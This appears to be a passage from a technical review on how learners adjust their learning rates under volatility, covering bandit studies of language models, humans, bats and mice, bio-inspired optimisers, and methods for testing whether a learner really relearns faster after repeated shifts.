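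In simpler bandit tasks, three models made very rigid choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two options for 100 trials, with 200 runs in each condition. When both options paid out 25% of the time and the models answered with as little randomness as possible, at least 90% of runs picked one option on 80 or more trials. After a loss, the models switched only 3% to 9% of the time.

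The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the options were equal and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was better. But the fit had no term for repeating the last choice, so a model that tended to repeat itself would look like a slow learner, whatever it had learned from the rewards. Nearly all the estimates of how strictly choices followed value also reached the fit's upper limit. Wang, Ward and Zhang take this as a sign that the choices were truly deterministic, though they suggest adding a repetition term in later work.

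Rigidity lost the models few rewards in this experiment because the odds never changed. One option gave a reward 75% of the time, so always choosing it would earn about 75 rewards, and all three models earned between about 73 and 74 at their best settings. In a bandit whose odds reverse, the same rigidity could lose them many more. More random sampling does not solve the problem, since it cut Gemini-2.5's rewards to about 50.

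Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1-70B trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested it on a two-option bandit task. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Averaged over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the newly better option. In some runs it never switched, and in others it went back and forth throughout. The original Llama model came closer to the expected pattern, although that pattern came from a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.5, not from people.

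Centaur was nevertheless better than Llama at predicting the simulated learner's next choice. To explain how this can happen, Namazova and colleagues give the example of a model that just repeats the previous choice. It predicts most trials correctly, because players usually repeat themselves, but it never adapts when it plays alone. Training on next-choice prediction may have pushed Centaur toward similar behavior.

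The answer format may also explain some of the rigidity. Wang, Ward and Zhang allowed only one token per choice, which left no room for written reasoning. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, at different levels of reasoning. The models pressed any of four buttons for up to 15 rounds, then had to name the one that showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time.

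Given the evidence GPT-5 had collected after 15 rounds, its final answer was on average 52% likely to be correct without extended reasoning and 80% likely with it. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from collecting poor evidence by only 3.0. The fitted model of behaviour also has a memory parameter that distinguishes players who overweight recent evidence from those who overweight early evidence. This parameter would be a useful measure in a changing task, but the special button in these games stayed the same throughout each game.

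None of these four studies varied how often conditions changed, so they can't show whether a language model infers volatility and adjusts its speed to match. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) sets a standard for such claims. Experimenters should show that behaviour changes after a shift while the weights stay fixed, compare different ways of storing the history, and test whether outdated entries in the context mislead the model. The last test matters because results from before a shift remain in the prompt alongside later ones.

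The volatile bandit would need few changes to run on a language model. Researchers could describe the two options in text, make the odds jump more often in some sessions than in others without telling the model, and fit a learning rate to each kind of session. They would also need to include a term for repetition, and to insert the same run of losses into quiet and volatile sessions to see whether the model responds differently.

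## What people and animals do, and what has been copied

Psychologists have tested people on versions of the volatile bandit for almost twenty years. In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World* (2007), Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. The chances of reward stayed constant in one block of trials and reversed every few dozen trials in another. The learning rates fitted to people's choices were higher in the block with reversals.

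Other laboratories have since found the same. But Foucault and Meyniel (2024) point out in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* that a learning rate fitted to choices is an average over many trials. It can't show whether people keep a high rate throughout a volatile block or raise it briefly after each change. The result for the volatile-bandit LSTM is ambiguous in the same way.

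### Measuring the rate at every observation

Foucault and Meyniel measured learning rates directly. Their 96 participants moved a slider to report their current estimate while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. The learning rate at each observation is the change in the estimate divided by the gap between the observation and the old estimate.

In one task, snowballs landed on the screen and participants estimated the position of a hidden thrower, who sometimes moved. In the other, they saw one colour at a time and estimated the share of blue on a hidden wheel, which the experimenters sometimes replaced. One colour gives much less information about the wheel than one landing position gives about the thrower. The bakery would have a similar problem if it recorded only whether it sold out each day, because a single sold-out day is possible at almost any level of demand.

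After the thrower moved, the average learning rate jumped almost to 1 at the first snowball and then dropped. After a change of wheel, it rose more gradually and was still raised at the eighth colour. In both tasks, the average curve correlated at 0.99 with that of an ideal learner. The two terms in the change-point rule explain the difference between the tasks. A surprising snowball immediately makes a change very probable, while a surprising colour mostly adds to the learner's uncertainty, which takes several observations to resolve.

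The 0.99 is for an average over all participants. Individual participants' estimates were less exact, with an average correlation with the ideal ones of 0.96 for positions and 0.80 for probabilities. The instructions also told participants that the thrower could move and the wheel could change, so they did not have to discover this themselves.

Machines can reproduce this pattern with the change-point rule, if someone supplies the noise level and the rate of change. The rule matches only people's behaviour, and Foucault and Meyniel make no claim about how the brain arrives at these rates.

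### Bats and foragers

Two studies found lower learning rates in the more volatile environment. In one of them, *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* (2023), Naamani, Shahar and colleagues put wild-caught bats, one at a time, in a tent with two feeders for four nights. One feeder gave mango juice on 80% of landings and the other on 20%. The feeders swapped roles after two nights for 15 bats (the stable group) and every hour for another 10 (the volatile group). The average fitted learning rate was 0.22 in the stable group and 0.14 in the volatile group. In simulations, the best rates were 0.4 for the stable condition and 1 for the volatile one.

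The bats in the volatile group chose no better than chance, with 44% of their landings rewarded, compared with 61% in the stable group. Naamani and colleagues doubt that these bats were using reinforcement learning. Rewards also had less and less effect on their next choice as the nights went on, so they may have stopped trying to track the feeders. In the wild, a tree does not empty and refill within two hours. The value of 0.14 is therefore poor evidence that bats learn more slowly when their environment changes faster.

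The other study, *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2025), is harder to dismiss. In it, 91 adolescents and 90 adults spent seven minutes picking apples in each of two virtual orchards. Each tree yielded less with every harvest, and moving to a new tree took six seconds. In the stable orchard, trees began with about 10 apples. In the volatile orchard, the trees switched every 30 choices between rich ones with about 13 apples and poor ones with about 7, which also ran out faster.

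Simulations showed that a higher learning rate would work better in the volatile orchard, and the researchers had preregistered the prediction that participants would use one. Both age groups used a lower learning rate instead. They also chose more randomly there, which did work better in the simulations. Those who increased their randomness the most collected somewhat more apples, although the correlation was only 0.19 and this analysis was exploratory.

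The participants had little chance to learn how volatile the orchard was. Each harvest took three seconds, so seven minutes allowed at most 140 choices and four switches. Both they and the bats may also have mistaken change for noise and lowered their learning rates, as Piray and Daw's model suggests a learner would if it couldn't detect drift.

### How the fitting can mislead

Fitted learning rates also depend on the model's other parameters. In the usual model of choice between two options, the log odds of choosing one are a sharpness parameter times the difference between their values. If a player gets a completely unexpected reward, so that the error is 1, the log odds shift by 1 whether the learning rate is 0.2 and the sharpness is 5, or the learning rate is 0.5 and the sharpness is 2.

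The two players differ only in how long the effect lasts. After five more choices of the same option, 33% of it remains for the first player and 3% for the second. It takes many choices to tell them apart, particularly when the choices are close to random, so a fitted model can easily show a change in sharpness as a change in learning rate, or the reverse. The bats' model had a third parameter, for forgetting between nights, which averaged 0.33 in the stable group and 0.55 in the volatile one. If that difference is real, the volatile group did discard old experience faster, although the learning rate did not reflect it.

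Lloyd and colleagues also fitted a learning rate for how fast people revise their estimate of an orchard's average yield, rather than the value of one option. As printed, their formula gives six seconds of travel less influence on that estimate than three seconds of picking, whereas an ordinary average over time would give the travel more. Their rates are not directly comparable with those from bandit tasks.

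Results also depend on which subjects are included. The next study excluded 57 of its 273 participants because they had not clearly beaten chance in both environments, a rule that would probably have excluded most of the bats in the volatile group too. There is good evidence that people raise their learning rate in volatile conditions when they can follow the changes, but it is much less clear what they do when they can't.

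### A learning rate for each place

Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, tested whether people can store a learning rate for each place and retrieve it when they return. Participants gambled in two virtual casinos, each with two slot machines and its own picture, screen position and colour. In the stable casino, the same machine was better for a whole block and paid out about 80% of the time. In the volatile casino, the better machine paid out 90% of the time, but the machines swapped roles every 16 to 24 visits. Nobody told the participants about this difference.

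Each trial took place in a randomly chosen casino, so half of all runs in one casino lasted a single trial. A learning rate that only rose after recent errors would carry over from one casino to the other. To show different rates in the two casinos, people had to switch rates when the casino changed.

The researchers compared six models of the choices. The learning rate was a single number, a pair of numbers (one after rewards and one after their absence), or a value that followed recent errors, and it was either shared by both casinos or specific to each. The model with a separate pair for each casino fitted best in all three experiments. None of the six combined a pair of rates with adjustment to recent errors, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a model.

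| | Participants analysed | Probability that the rate was higher in the volatile casino, after a reward | The same, after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 36 | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Experiment 2 | 51 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Experiment 3, learning phase | 129 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Experiment 3, equal volatility | 129 | 0.312 | 0.905 |

Switching after unrewarded choices, a simpler measure, agreed with the fits. People were more likely to try the other machine on their next visit in the volatile casino than in the stable one. In a control phase of Experiment 1 with two new casinos, both stable, switching rates did not clearly differ.

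Each block introduced new slot machines, so a participant who had learned only about particular machines would have had to start again. Instead, the gap between the casinos seemed to widen from block to block. The evidence for this was inconclusive in Experiment 2 (probability 0.89) and stronger in Experiment 3 (0.98).

Experiment 3 ended with the most direct test of whether people had attached a learning rate to each casino. Without warning, both casinos moved to the same intermediate volatility. In each, one machine paid out 85% of the time and the other 15%, and the two swapped every 29 to 37 visits. If people had attached a learning rate to each casino, the old difference in learning rates should have persisted for a while. It persisted only after unrewarded choices, and only as a trend. The probability of a difference rose to 0.95 when the researchers looked at the trials before the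 second swap. After the first swap, more people had found the better machine by the third and fourth visits in the formerly volatile casino than in the other one.

The evidence for this trace is fragile. Simoens and colleagues chose both of these closer analyses after seeing the main result, and did not correct the visit-by-visit comparison for the number of visits tested. They had also doubled the planned sample because the first run was inconclusive, and the second run gave much the same result. Still, a trace that fades within 100 visits to each casino is what we would expect from people who keep adjusting. It appeared after unrewarded choices, which matter most for noticing a swap.

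Luketina and colleagues' contextual meta-gradients are the nearest machine equivalent, since they also learn a setting for each situation and apply it at once. However, the context was the agent's recent reward, so the agent had to do badly before its exploration rose, whereas a person entering the volatile casino could use the right rate on the first trial. The bakery's forecaster could do the same if each day were labelled with its kind of period. But the casinos had only two labels, which were always visible, and in most data streams the learner has to work out which situation it is in.

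### Mice that learn how to learn

In Wang and colleagues' recurrent agent, slow weight changes during training produced a second, faster form of learning that ran on the network's activity. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for a similar arrangement in mice. Each mouse chose between two spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to be loaded with water, and the better side changed without a signal every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice increasingly based their choices on recent rewards and chose the better side more often.

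The researchers then blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose neurons track the value of options. They gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses (the connections between neurons) need in order to strengthen. The light prevented new strengthening but left existing connections intact. Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice through 30 training sessions. They did as well as five control mice in the first five sessions but improved more slowly afterwards.

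Hattori and colleagues also trained five other mice normally until they were experts, then blocked plasticity in every other session. The mice followed the changes just as well in the sessions with plasticity blocked as in the others. But when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex before the choice on about 13% of trials, the influence of past rewards largely disappeared on those trials and returned on the following ones. Expert mice therefore needed the region's activity for trial-by-trial learning, but apparently did not need new strengthening of its synapses.

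With only five mice, a small effect could have gone undetected. The light blocked only one kind of plasticity, and expert mice might use faster kinds or rely on plasticity in other brain regions. Blocking that one kind during training also delayed the improvement but didn't prevent it.

A further experiment makes it less likely that mice in such tasks only memorise one apparatus. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave nine mice ten reversal problems with the same rules but different layouts of the ports they had to poke. The mice needed fewer trials to adapt to a reversal on later problems, even though each new layout required different movements. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the same neurons tended to represent the same stage of a trial in every layout, while the activity of neurons in the hippocampus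 depended more on the layout.

Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the mouse task, updating the weights only between sessions of 500 trials. As with Wang and colleagues' agent, this produced a fast learner. But the researchers imposed the separation between fast and slow learning on the networks, whereas the mice's synapses could presumably change at any time.

The networks also learned to alternate between spouts, which the mice did not. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the next visit, so checking the neglected side occasionally was worthwhile. Unlike the mice, the networks learned by backpropagation, which the researchers describe as nonbiological. The experiment supports the division of labour between slow and fast learning, but provides little evidence about how the slow part works in a brain.

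### Remembering errors or recognising contexts

People who adapt to a disturbance of their movements and then lose that adaptation usually adapt faster when they meet the same disturbance again. In a typical experiment, a robotic handle pushes the person's hand sideways as they reach for a target. The faster adaptation is a case of relearning savings, and there are two rival explanations for it.

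Herzfeld and colleagues proposed in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning* (2014) that the brain stores how much to learn from particular errors. The fraction of an error that people corrected on their next movement rose when disturbances tended to persist from one movement to the next, and fell when disturbances tended to reverse. The change was specific to the errors people had experienced.

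Herzfeld and colleagues' model, like IDBD, compares the signs of successive errors. But IDBD adjusts one step size per weight, whatever the size of the error, while their model adjusts how strongly a person corrects errors similar to the one just made. When the disturbance returns, it causes those errors again, and the person already corrects them strongly.

In the bakery example, the forecaster would learn that an error of +60 usually lasts and an error of +15 usually doesn't. The next time the office fills, it would take a large step without having stored the number 260.

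Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert argued in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (2021) that much of this apparent change in learning rate comes from recognizing contexts. In their model, people keep a separate memory for each context and constantly estimate how likely each context is. Their movement combines the memories, weighted by those probabilities. An error can change the memories, the weighting, or both.

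Suppose the bakery holds two memories, 200 loaves for an empty office and 260 for a full one, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the office is full, so its forecast is 203. Sales of 260 then raise that chance to 95%, and the forecast becomes 257. The step size calculated from these numbers would be 0.95, although neither memory has changed.

This model explains savings and the effect of consistent disturbances on the learning rate, along with several effects that a memory of errors doesn't directly explain. One is spontaneous recovery, in which an old adaptation reappears after training has apparently erased it. Heald and colleagues also predicted that a brief return of the original disturbance would bring the old adaptation back, and confirmed this in an experiment.

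The two explanations differ most clearly when a familiar error requires a new forecast. If demand jumps from 150 to 210, the error is again +60. A memory of errors would help, because errors of that size have lasted before, while a memory of contexts wouldn't help and might even push the forecast towards 260. Both kinds of memory could operate in the same person, and faster adaptation when the original disturbance returns can't distinguish between them.

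Engineers have tested the recognition account more fully, with Zhan and colleagues' pool of forecasters and Wu and colleagues' stored example rows. Wu and colleagues' best runs differ from the human case because the experimenters recognised the context by hand, whereas the people in Heald and colleagues' model infer it themselves. Contextual meta-gradients come close to a memory of errors because their response to poor results outlasts any one shift, but they do not keep a separate sensitivity for each size of error.

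### Copying synapses and neuromodulators

How easily a synapse changes depends on its history, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, act on many neurons at once and alter both their excitability and how readily their synapses change. Metaplasticity resembles giving each weight in an artificial network a separate step size set by that weight's history, and neuromodulation resembles a signal sent to the whole network.

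Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, turn the first idea into an optimiser called SynGAP. It keeps a running average of each weight's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. Leaving out two small constants, it then multiplies the weight's gradient by

1 − tanh(c × Fisher information)

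Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and the optimiser sets c so that a weight of average importance loses a chosen share of its update. If that share is half, a weight three times as important as average keeps about 7% of its update, and an unimportant weight keeps nearly all of its update. SynGAP can therefore almost stop some updates, whereas Adam only evens out their size.

On Split CIFAR-100, which presents 100 classes of small images in ten groups, SynGAP finished with 27.3% accuracy over all classes, compared with 7.6% for Adam and 17.6% for rehearsal of stored examples alone. Training on everything at once gave 67.8%, so most of the loss from sequential training remained. On a second benchmark, CORe50, SynGAP beat rehearsal by only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Like rehearsal, SynGAP needs a store of old examples. Its effect on forgetting is uncertain because Aguilar and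 colleagues report two different forgetting scores for rehearsal, 48.6 and 54.2, compared with 37.9 for SynGAP.

These tests cover only the protective side of metaplasticity. SynGAP never raises a weight's step size above its normal level, and it does not account for whether a weight's correct value is changing. In the 20-input flipping problem, the inputs have equal variance, so every weight has the same Fisher information and SynGAP would slow the five flipping weights as much as the 15 constant ones. SynGAP also decays importance at the same rate throughout the network, which Aguilar and colleagues list as a limitation.

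In *NeuMoSync* (2026), Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues start from neuromodulation. A small controller network reads the current input and a description of every neuron in a main network, including its recent activity. For each neuron it produces four numbers. One sets the slope of the neuron's response to negative inputs and another adds an offset to its output. The other two determine the weights used for the prediction:

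weights used = first number × current weights + second number × slow average of past weights

Ordinary gradient descent trains the controller and the main network together, with no signal marking task changes. Razavi Rohani and colleagues measured average accuracy over the first fifth of the training normally given to a task, both for networks starting from random weights and for trained networks returning to tasks from earlier in the sequence. The table compares NeuMoSync with the best other method in each case.

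| Tasks | From random weights: NeuMoSync | Best other | Return to an earlier task: NeuMoSync | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Random labels, MNIST | 10.1 | 10.7 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled labels, CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 37.2 | 45.9 | 43.3 |
| Rearranged pixels, MNIST | 30.0 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| New classes, CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
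| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 68.0 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |

NeuMoSync's advantage came from earlier training, and it was never the fastest learner from random weights. The advantage was largest on the random-label tasks, which pair images with arbitrary labels, so knowing the old answers doesn't help with a new task. Yet accuracy on new random-label CIFAR-10 tasks also rose, from 10.7% with random weights to 16.1% after training on earlier tasks. The network seems to have become better at memorising in general. On the two benchmarks with new classes, where earlier features should be most useful, another method recovered slightly better on old tasks.

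The comparison with neuromodulators is loose. When a task changed, the first of the two weight multipliers shrank sharply, which reduced the influence of the current weights. With plain gradient descent, this would also slow learning. Halving the multiplier halves both the gradient that reaches a weight and the effect of any change to that weight, so the weights used for prediction would move a quarter as far. NeuMoSync was trained with Adam, which would partly offset this by rescaling the gradients. Even so, the controller first responded to a shift by suppressing old answers, whereas the people in Foucault and Meyniel's tasks raised their learning rate.

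A real neuromodulator also sends roughly the same signal to many cells, while this controller gives every neuron its own four numbers. Performance fell sharply when each neuron had to learn fixed values for itself, so coordination mattered. This result supports using a global controller, but it isn't evidence for the particular way brains may use one.

### Mutation rates

Evolution adjusts the mutation rate, which is something like a step size, over generations and without any organism learning. A higher mutation rate gives a population more variants to select from, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful. When the environment changes, more of the possible mutations are useful, so a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with the useful mutations it helps produce. Once the population is well adapted, selection acts against the gene because of the harmful mutations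 it causes.

Engineers have copied this in evolution strategies, which optimise by making random changes, or mutations, to candidate solutions and keeping the better solutions. A rule that Ingo Rechenberg introduced in the 1970s makes the mutations larger when more than a fifth of them are improvements and smaller when fewer are. In other versions, each candidate carries its own mutation size, which also mutates and undergoes selection.

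Selection doesn't reliably find the best rate, though. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2008), Clune and colleagues let self-copying computer programs evolve their own mutation rates. The rates settled far below the value that gave the fastest long-term adaptation. They came close to it only in a simplified world where programs never had to get worse before they could improve. A high mutation rate does harm immediately, but its benefits may come many generations later, and selection has usually removed it by then. An outer loop that tunes a learning rate has the same problem if its horizon is too short to include the later benefits.

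## Testing whether a learner has really become faster

Suppose the bakery's forecaster takes 22 days to adjust the first time the office fills and only 9 days the fourth time. The owner might conclude that it has learned to adapt faster, but there are four quite different explanations:

- The forecaster now uses a higher step size.
- Its estimate never went all the way back to 200 loaves, so it kept part of the old solution.
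- It starts from a better point, one from which any likely level of demand is quick to reach.
- It recognises the situation and retrieves a stored solution.

The explanation matters because a retained or stored solution won't help when demand moves to a level the shop has never seen.

### Recording each recovery

The basic test repeats one shift many times and counts the updates to recovery at each return:

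1. Choose a recovery threshold before the test starts, such as closing nine tenths of the gap.
2. Let the learner settle in one condition, switch to the other, and count updates until its error stays below the threshold.
3. Switch back, let it settle again, and repeat, varying the time between switches.
4. At each return, also record the error before the first update and how much each of the next few updates removes.
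5. Run a second copy through the same data, resetting it before each return to its state before the first visit. If this copy also speeds up, the later shifts were simply easier.

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) summarizes recovery times in one number, the slope of a line fitted to them over a system's lifetime. The slope is negative if the system recovers faster as it gains experience and positive if it slows down, as networks that lose plasticity do. The measure needs many repetitions of each task.

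The individual counts are worth plotting too, because improvement may come all at once. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), a reward alternated between two opposite corners. Agents whose values were linked to slower hidden variables took a long time to find the reward after the first switch but much less time after later ones. An ordinary agent took a long time after every switch.

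### Two learners with the same recovery time

If we measure the forecaster's error as a share of the change in demand, the error starts at 1 and the forecaster has recovered when it reaches 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, each update leaves 90% of the remaining error, so recovery takes 22 updates, as before.

A learner that retained three quarters of the old solution starts at 0.25. With the same step size it needs 9 updates, because 0.25 × 0.9⁹ is just under 0.1. A learner that forgot everything but raised its step size to 0.226 also needs 9, because 0.774⁹ is just under 0.1.

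If demand now jumps by the same amount to a new level, the learner that retained the old solution needs 22 updates and the one with the higher step size needs 9.

The two learners also differ in their first error on the familiar shift, which is 0.25 for one and 1 for the other. In the bakery, noise of 10 loaves is only a sixth of a 60-loaf change, so a single return of the shift would usually be enough to see the difference.

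Both causes can act together. A learner that retained half of the old solution and raised its step size to 0.164 would again recover in 9 updates. On a new shift it would need 13. The higher step size therefore accounts for the improvement from 22 updates to 13, and retention accounts for the improvement from 13 to 9.

A low first error is less informative in a neural network. Updates rarely remove a constant share of the loss, and a good starting point may not have a low loss before any updates. MAML, for instance, chooses starting weights that give a low loss after an update. To distinguish a better starting point from a larger step size, a test therefore needs both new shifts that resemble the old ones and new shifts of an unfamiliar kind.

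### Four controls

The table shows what to expect from each control if one explanation accounts for all of the improvement.

| Control | Higher step size | Retained solution | Better starting point | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shift of the same size | Fast | Slow | Fast if it resembles earlier shifts | Slow |
| Stored memory removed, weights kept | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Learning frozen at the return | No recovery | Starts with a small error and stays there | Stays at its starting error | Recovers |
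| Pure noise added, no shift | Less steady estimate | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless noise triggers retrieval |

Testing on a new shift can show that a learner has done more than retain old answers. NeuMoSync, for example, also improved on new random-label tasks. The new shift has to be as difficult as the familiar one. The safest design uses two shifts and swaps their roles between runs, so that each is the familiar one half the time.

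**Stored memory** includes anything the learner keeps outside its main weights, such as a pool of forecasters or an agent's notes. When both the old solution and the step sizes are inside the learner, the experimenter can separate their effects by copying the learned step sizes into a learner with the original weights. In the example, the resulting learner would take 9 updates if the step size had risen and 22 if the first learner had only retained part of the old solution.

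**Frozen learning.** To stop a recurrent network or a language model from learning, the experimenter has to freeze its weights and also keep resetting the recurrent network's state or clearing earlier results from the language model's prompt.

When demand is constant apart from noise, the earlier formula gives an average squared gap of 0.053 times the noise variance at a step size of 0.1 and 0.127 times at 0.226. The faster learner's average squared gap is therefore 2.4 times as large. A learner that raises its step size only after real shifts avoids most of this extra error. If the step size rises when only the noise has increased, the learner is responding to noise as if it were a real shift.

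A learner may become faster for more than one reason at once. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), a network uses gates to switch between sets of weights. With practice, each set specialised in one task, which made the gates switch faster. The network became better at recognising tasks because its retained solutions had improved. A forgetful version of the same network slowed down with practice.

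### Removing memory from language-model agents

For agents built on language models, removing memory is often the easiest control. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran agents through sequences of related problems. In one sequence, an agent answered 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, and the database changed format halfway through. Each system also attempted every problem without any memory of the others. Its gain was

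(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

This prevents a strong model from getting credit for things it could already do. The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt.

Asawa and colleagues also measured gain separately on the first problem after each change, when only earlier knowledge can help, and on later problems, when the agent has had feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain on the first problems, so it benefited mainly from learning within the current conditions. These separate measurements still show how well an agent performs with memory, but not whether it recovers faster after each successive change.

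In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 20 newer models with and without stored experience in 18 simulated applications that changed without notice. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74 out of 100 with stored experience and 25 without it. But even with stored experience, it averaged only 39 on the first task affected by a change. After that task, no model's notes contained more than 38% of the information the change had made necessary.

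Huang and colleagues checked the agent's notes because task scores may not show what it will carry into the next return. If a delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same, an agent may find the directory and finish the task without correcting its notes. It may also rewrite the entry and lose the policy. In both cases, it gets the same score as an agent that updates the directory and keeps the policy. Huang and colleagues also measured how soon the notes became fully correct, but this measure includes things the agent had never recorded before, so a high score doesn't establish faster relearning.

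### Relearning savings in neural networks

Relearning savings are the reduction in training needed to regain something a learner seems to have forgotten. They can appear even when the learning rate setting stays the same. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an ordinary image network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added one question at a time while continuing to train the network on the earlier ones. The training needed to bring the network back to 95% accuracy on an old question fell with each repetition, roughly as a power law.

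From the third question on, new questions also became easier to learn, which suggests a better starting point as well as retention. But the second question took longer to learn than the first and caused heavy forgetting of it, so a test that stopped there would have given the opposite impression. The learning rate setting stayed at 0.0005 throughout, although the optimiser, Adam, could still change the size of individual updates.

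Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, isolated the effect of having learned a particular fact. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, and the material was 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Zhou gave copies of the model one of three matched histories for each fact:

- training on the correct fact
- training on the same names and answers, but never paired correctly
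- training on a wrong answer to the same question

Each fact took every role across the runs, so an easy fact could not favour one history. All copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou retrained each fact with a new optimiser and the same fixed learning rate, so a higher learning rate can't explain any difference between the histories.

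On the 192 facts reserved for the final test, copies that had once learned a fact improved more over the first 16 updates than copies that had only seen its parts. This held in all three training seeds. Training on a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. But the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and hidden a small benefit from practice.

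The model needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates before a fact it had never seen reached a 90% probability among eight possible answers. If it had learned the fact before, it needed about 0.69 fewer updates, a reduction of about 18%. This estimate is rough because Zhou interpolated between measurements after 2 and 4 updates, and in one of the three seeds the range of uncertainty included no reduction.

The 18% also includes a head start, because forgetting was only partial and the copies that had learned a fact still slightly favoured the right answer. Zhou's main measure subtracts each copy's starting level, and the advantage remained after a further adjustment for the difference in starting levels. But the main measure works poorly when a model still retains a fact well. It was strongly negative before any forgetting, because the model had little left to gain.

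Zhou could not test complete forgetting. Harsher training made the copies nearly equal, but only by damaging the whole model. The results come from one small model and invented facts, so the size of the saving may differ for other models or for facts learned from ordinary text. But they do show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that earlier training has left no trace.

### Recovering by retrieving a stored solution

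Storing whole solutions can save a learner much more than a fraction of an update. *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (Yoon, 2026) describes an image classifier whose main weights stay frozen. For each task, the system trains small add-on matrices (LoRA modules) and keeps compressed copies in a memory bank. When a task arrives, it compares the task's data with the stored tasks and reloads the modules from the most similar ones.

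In the first test, three tasks repeated in a fixed cycle, and Yoon counted the training batches needed to regain 97% of a task's original accuracy. The system averaged 3.3 batches, compared with 14.7 for a heuristic that chooses which modules to train by the size of their gradients. Counting stopped at 15 batches, so an average of 14.7 means the heuristic rarely recovered before the cutoff, and the true difference may be larger. Both methods had the memory bank, so this comparison doesn't measure the bank's value. Using the modules in rotation took 4.1 batches, but the difference between 4.1 and 3.3 is smaller than the variation between runs.

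In a separate test on a five-task cycle, removing the bank increased recovery time from 1.3 batches to 13.3. In another comparison, a rule that copied the settings of the most similar stored task needed no training batches, which no increase in step size could achieve. When Yoon limited the size of the bank, the learner recovered in about 2 to 5 batches on tasks still in it, but did not recover within 15 batches on tasks dropped from it.

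The main reason the system recovers quickly is that it retrieves stored solutions, much as people may do when they recognise a familiar disturbance of their movements. There is no reason to expect the same speed on a task with no close match in the bank. Tests of such a system should report recovery times separately for stored, dropped and new tasks, because an average over all three depends mainly on how often old tasks return.

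All these figures come from only three seeds. When Yoon varied the number of tasks between visits, no method recovered within 15 batches after one or three intervening tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the three-task cycle, where there are two intervening tasks. The system also receives its data task by task, so the counts leave out the time a deployed learner would need to detect a change.

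### Recovery before the old condition returns

Repeating conditions in a fixed order can itself make a learner look faster. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, one after another, and repeated the sequence five times. As expected, the loss on the first article rose as training moved on to others. But in the second pass it peaked after about 60 articles and then fell. By the time the model reached the first article again, it had regained more than half of what it had forgotten.

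Yang and colleagues call this effect anticipatory recovery. The articles never appeared together in a prompt, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the order on each pass. It was stronger in larger models and also appeared, more weakly, in models with random starting weights.

Training seems to make the model represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so an update on one also helps with those near it in the sequence. It helps with earlier articles almost as much as later ones, so the model has probably not learned which article comes next. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple mathematical model, but this does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

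The optimiser was plain gradient descent, so anticipatory recovery doesn't require an adaptive step size. In a test that always repeats A, B, C, the learner's error on A may partly recover before A returns. The learner would then need fewer updates after the return, which could be mistaken for faster adaptation. An experimenter can detect this by shuffling the order in some runs and comparing the error on A just before each return in the shuffled and fixed-order runs. Yoon's runs with and without the bank both used a fixed order, so anticipatory recovery is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.3 and 13.3 batches.

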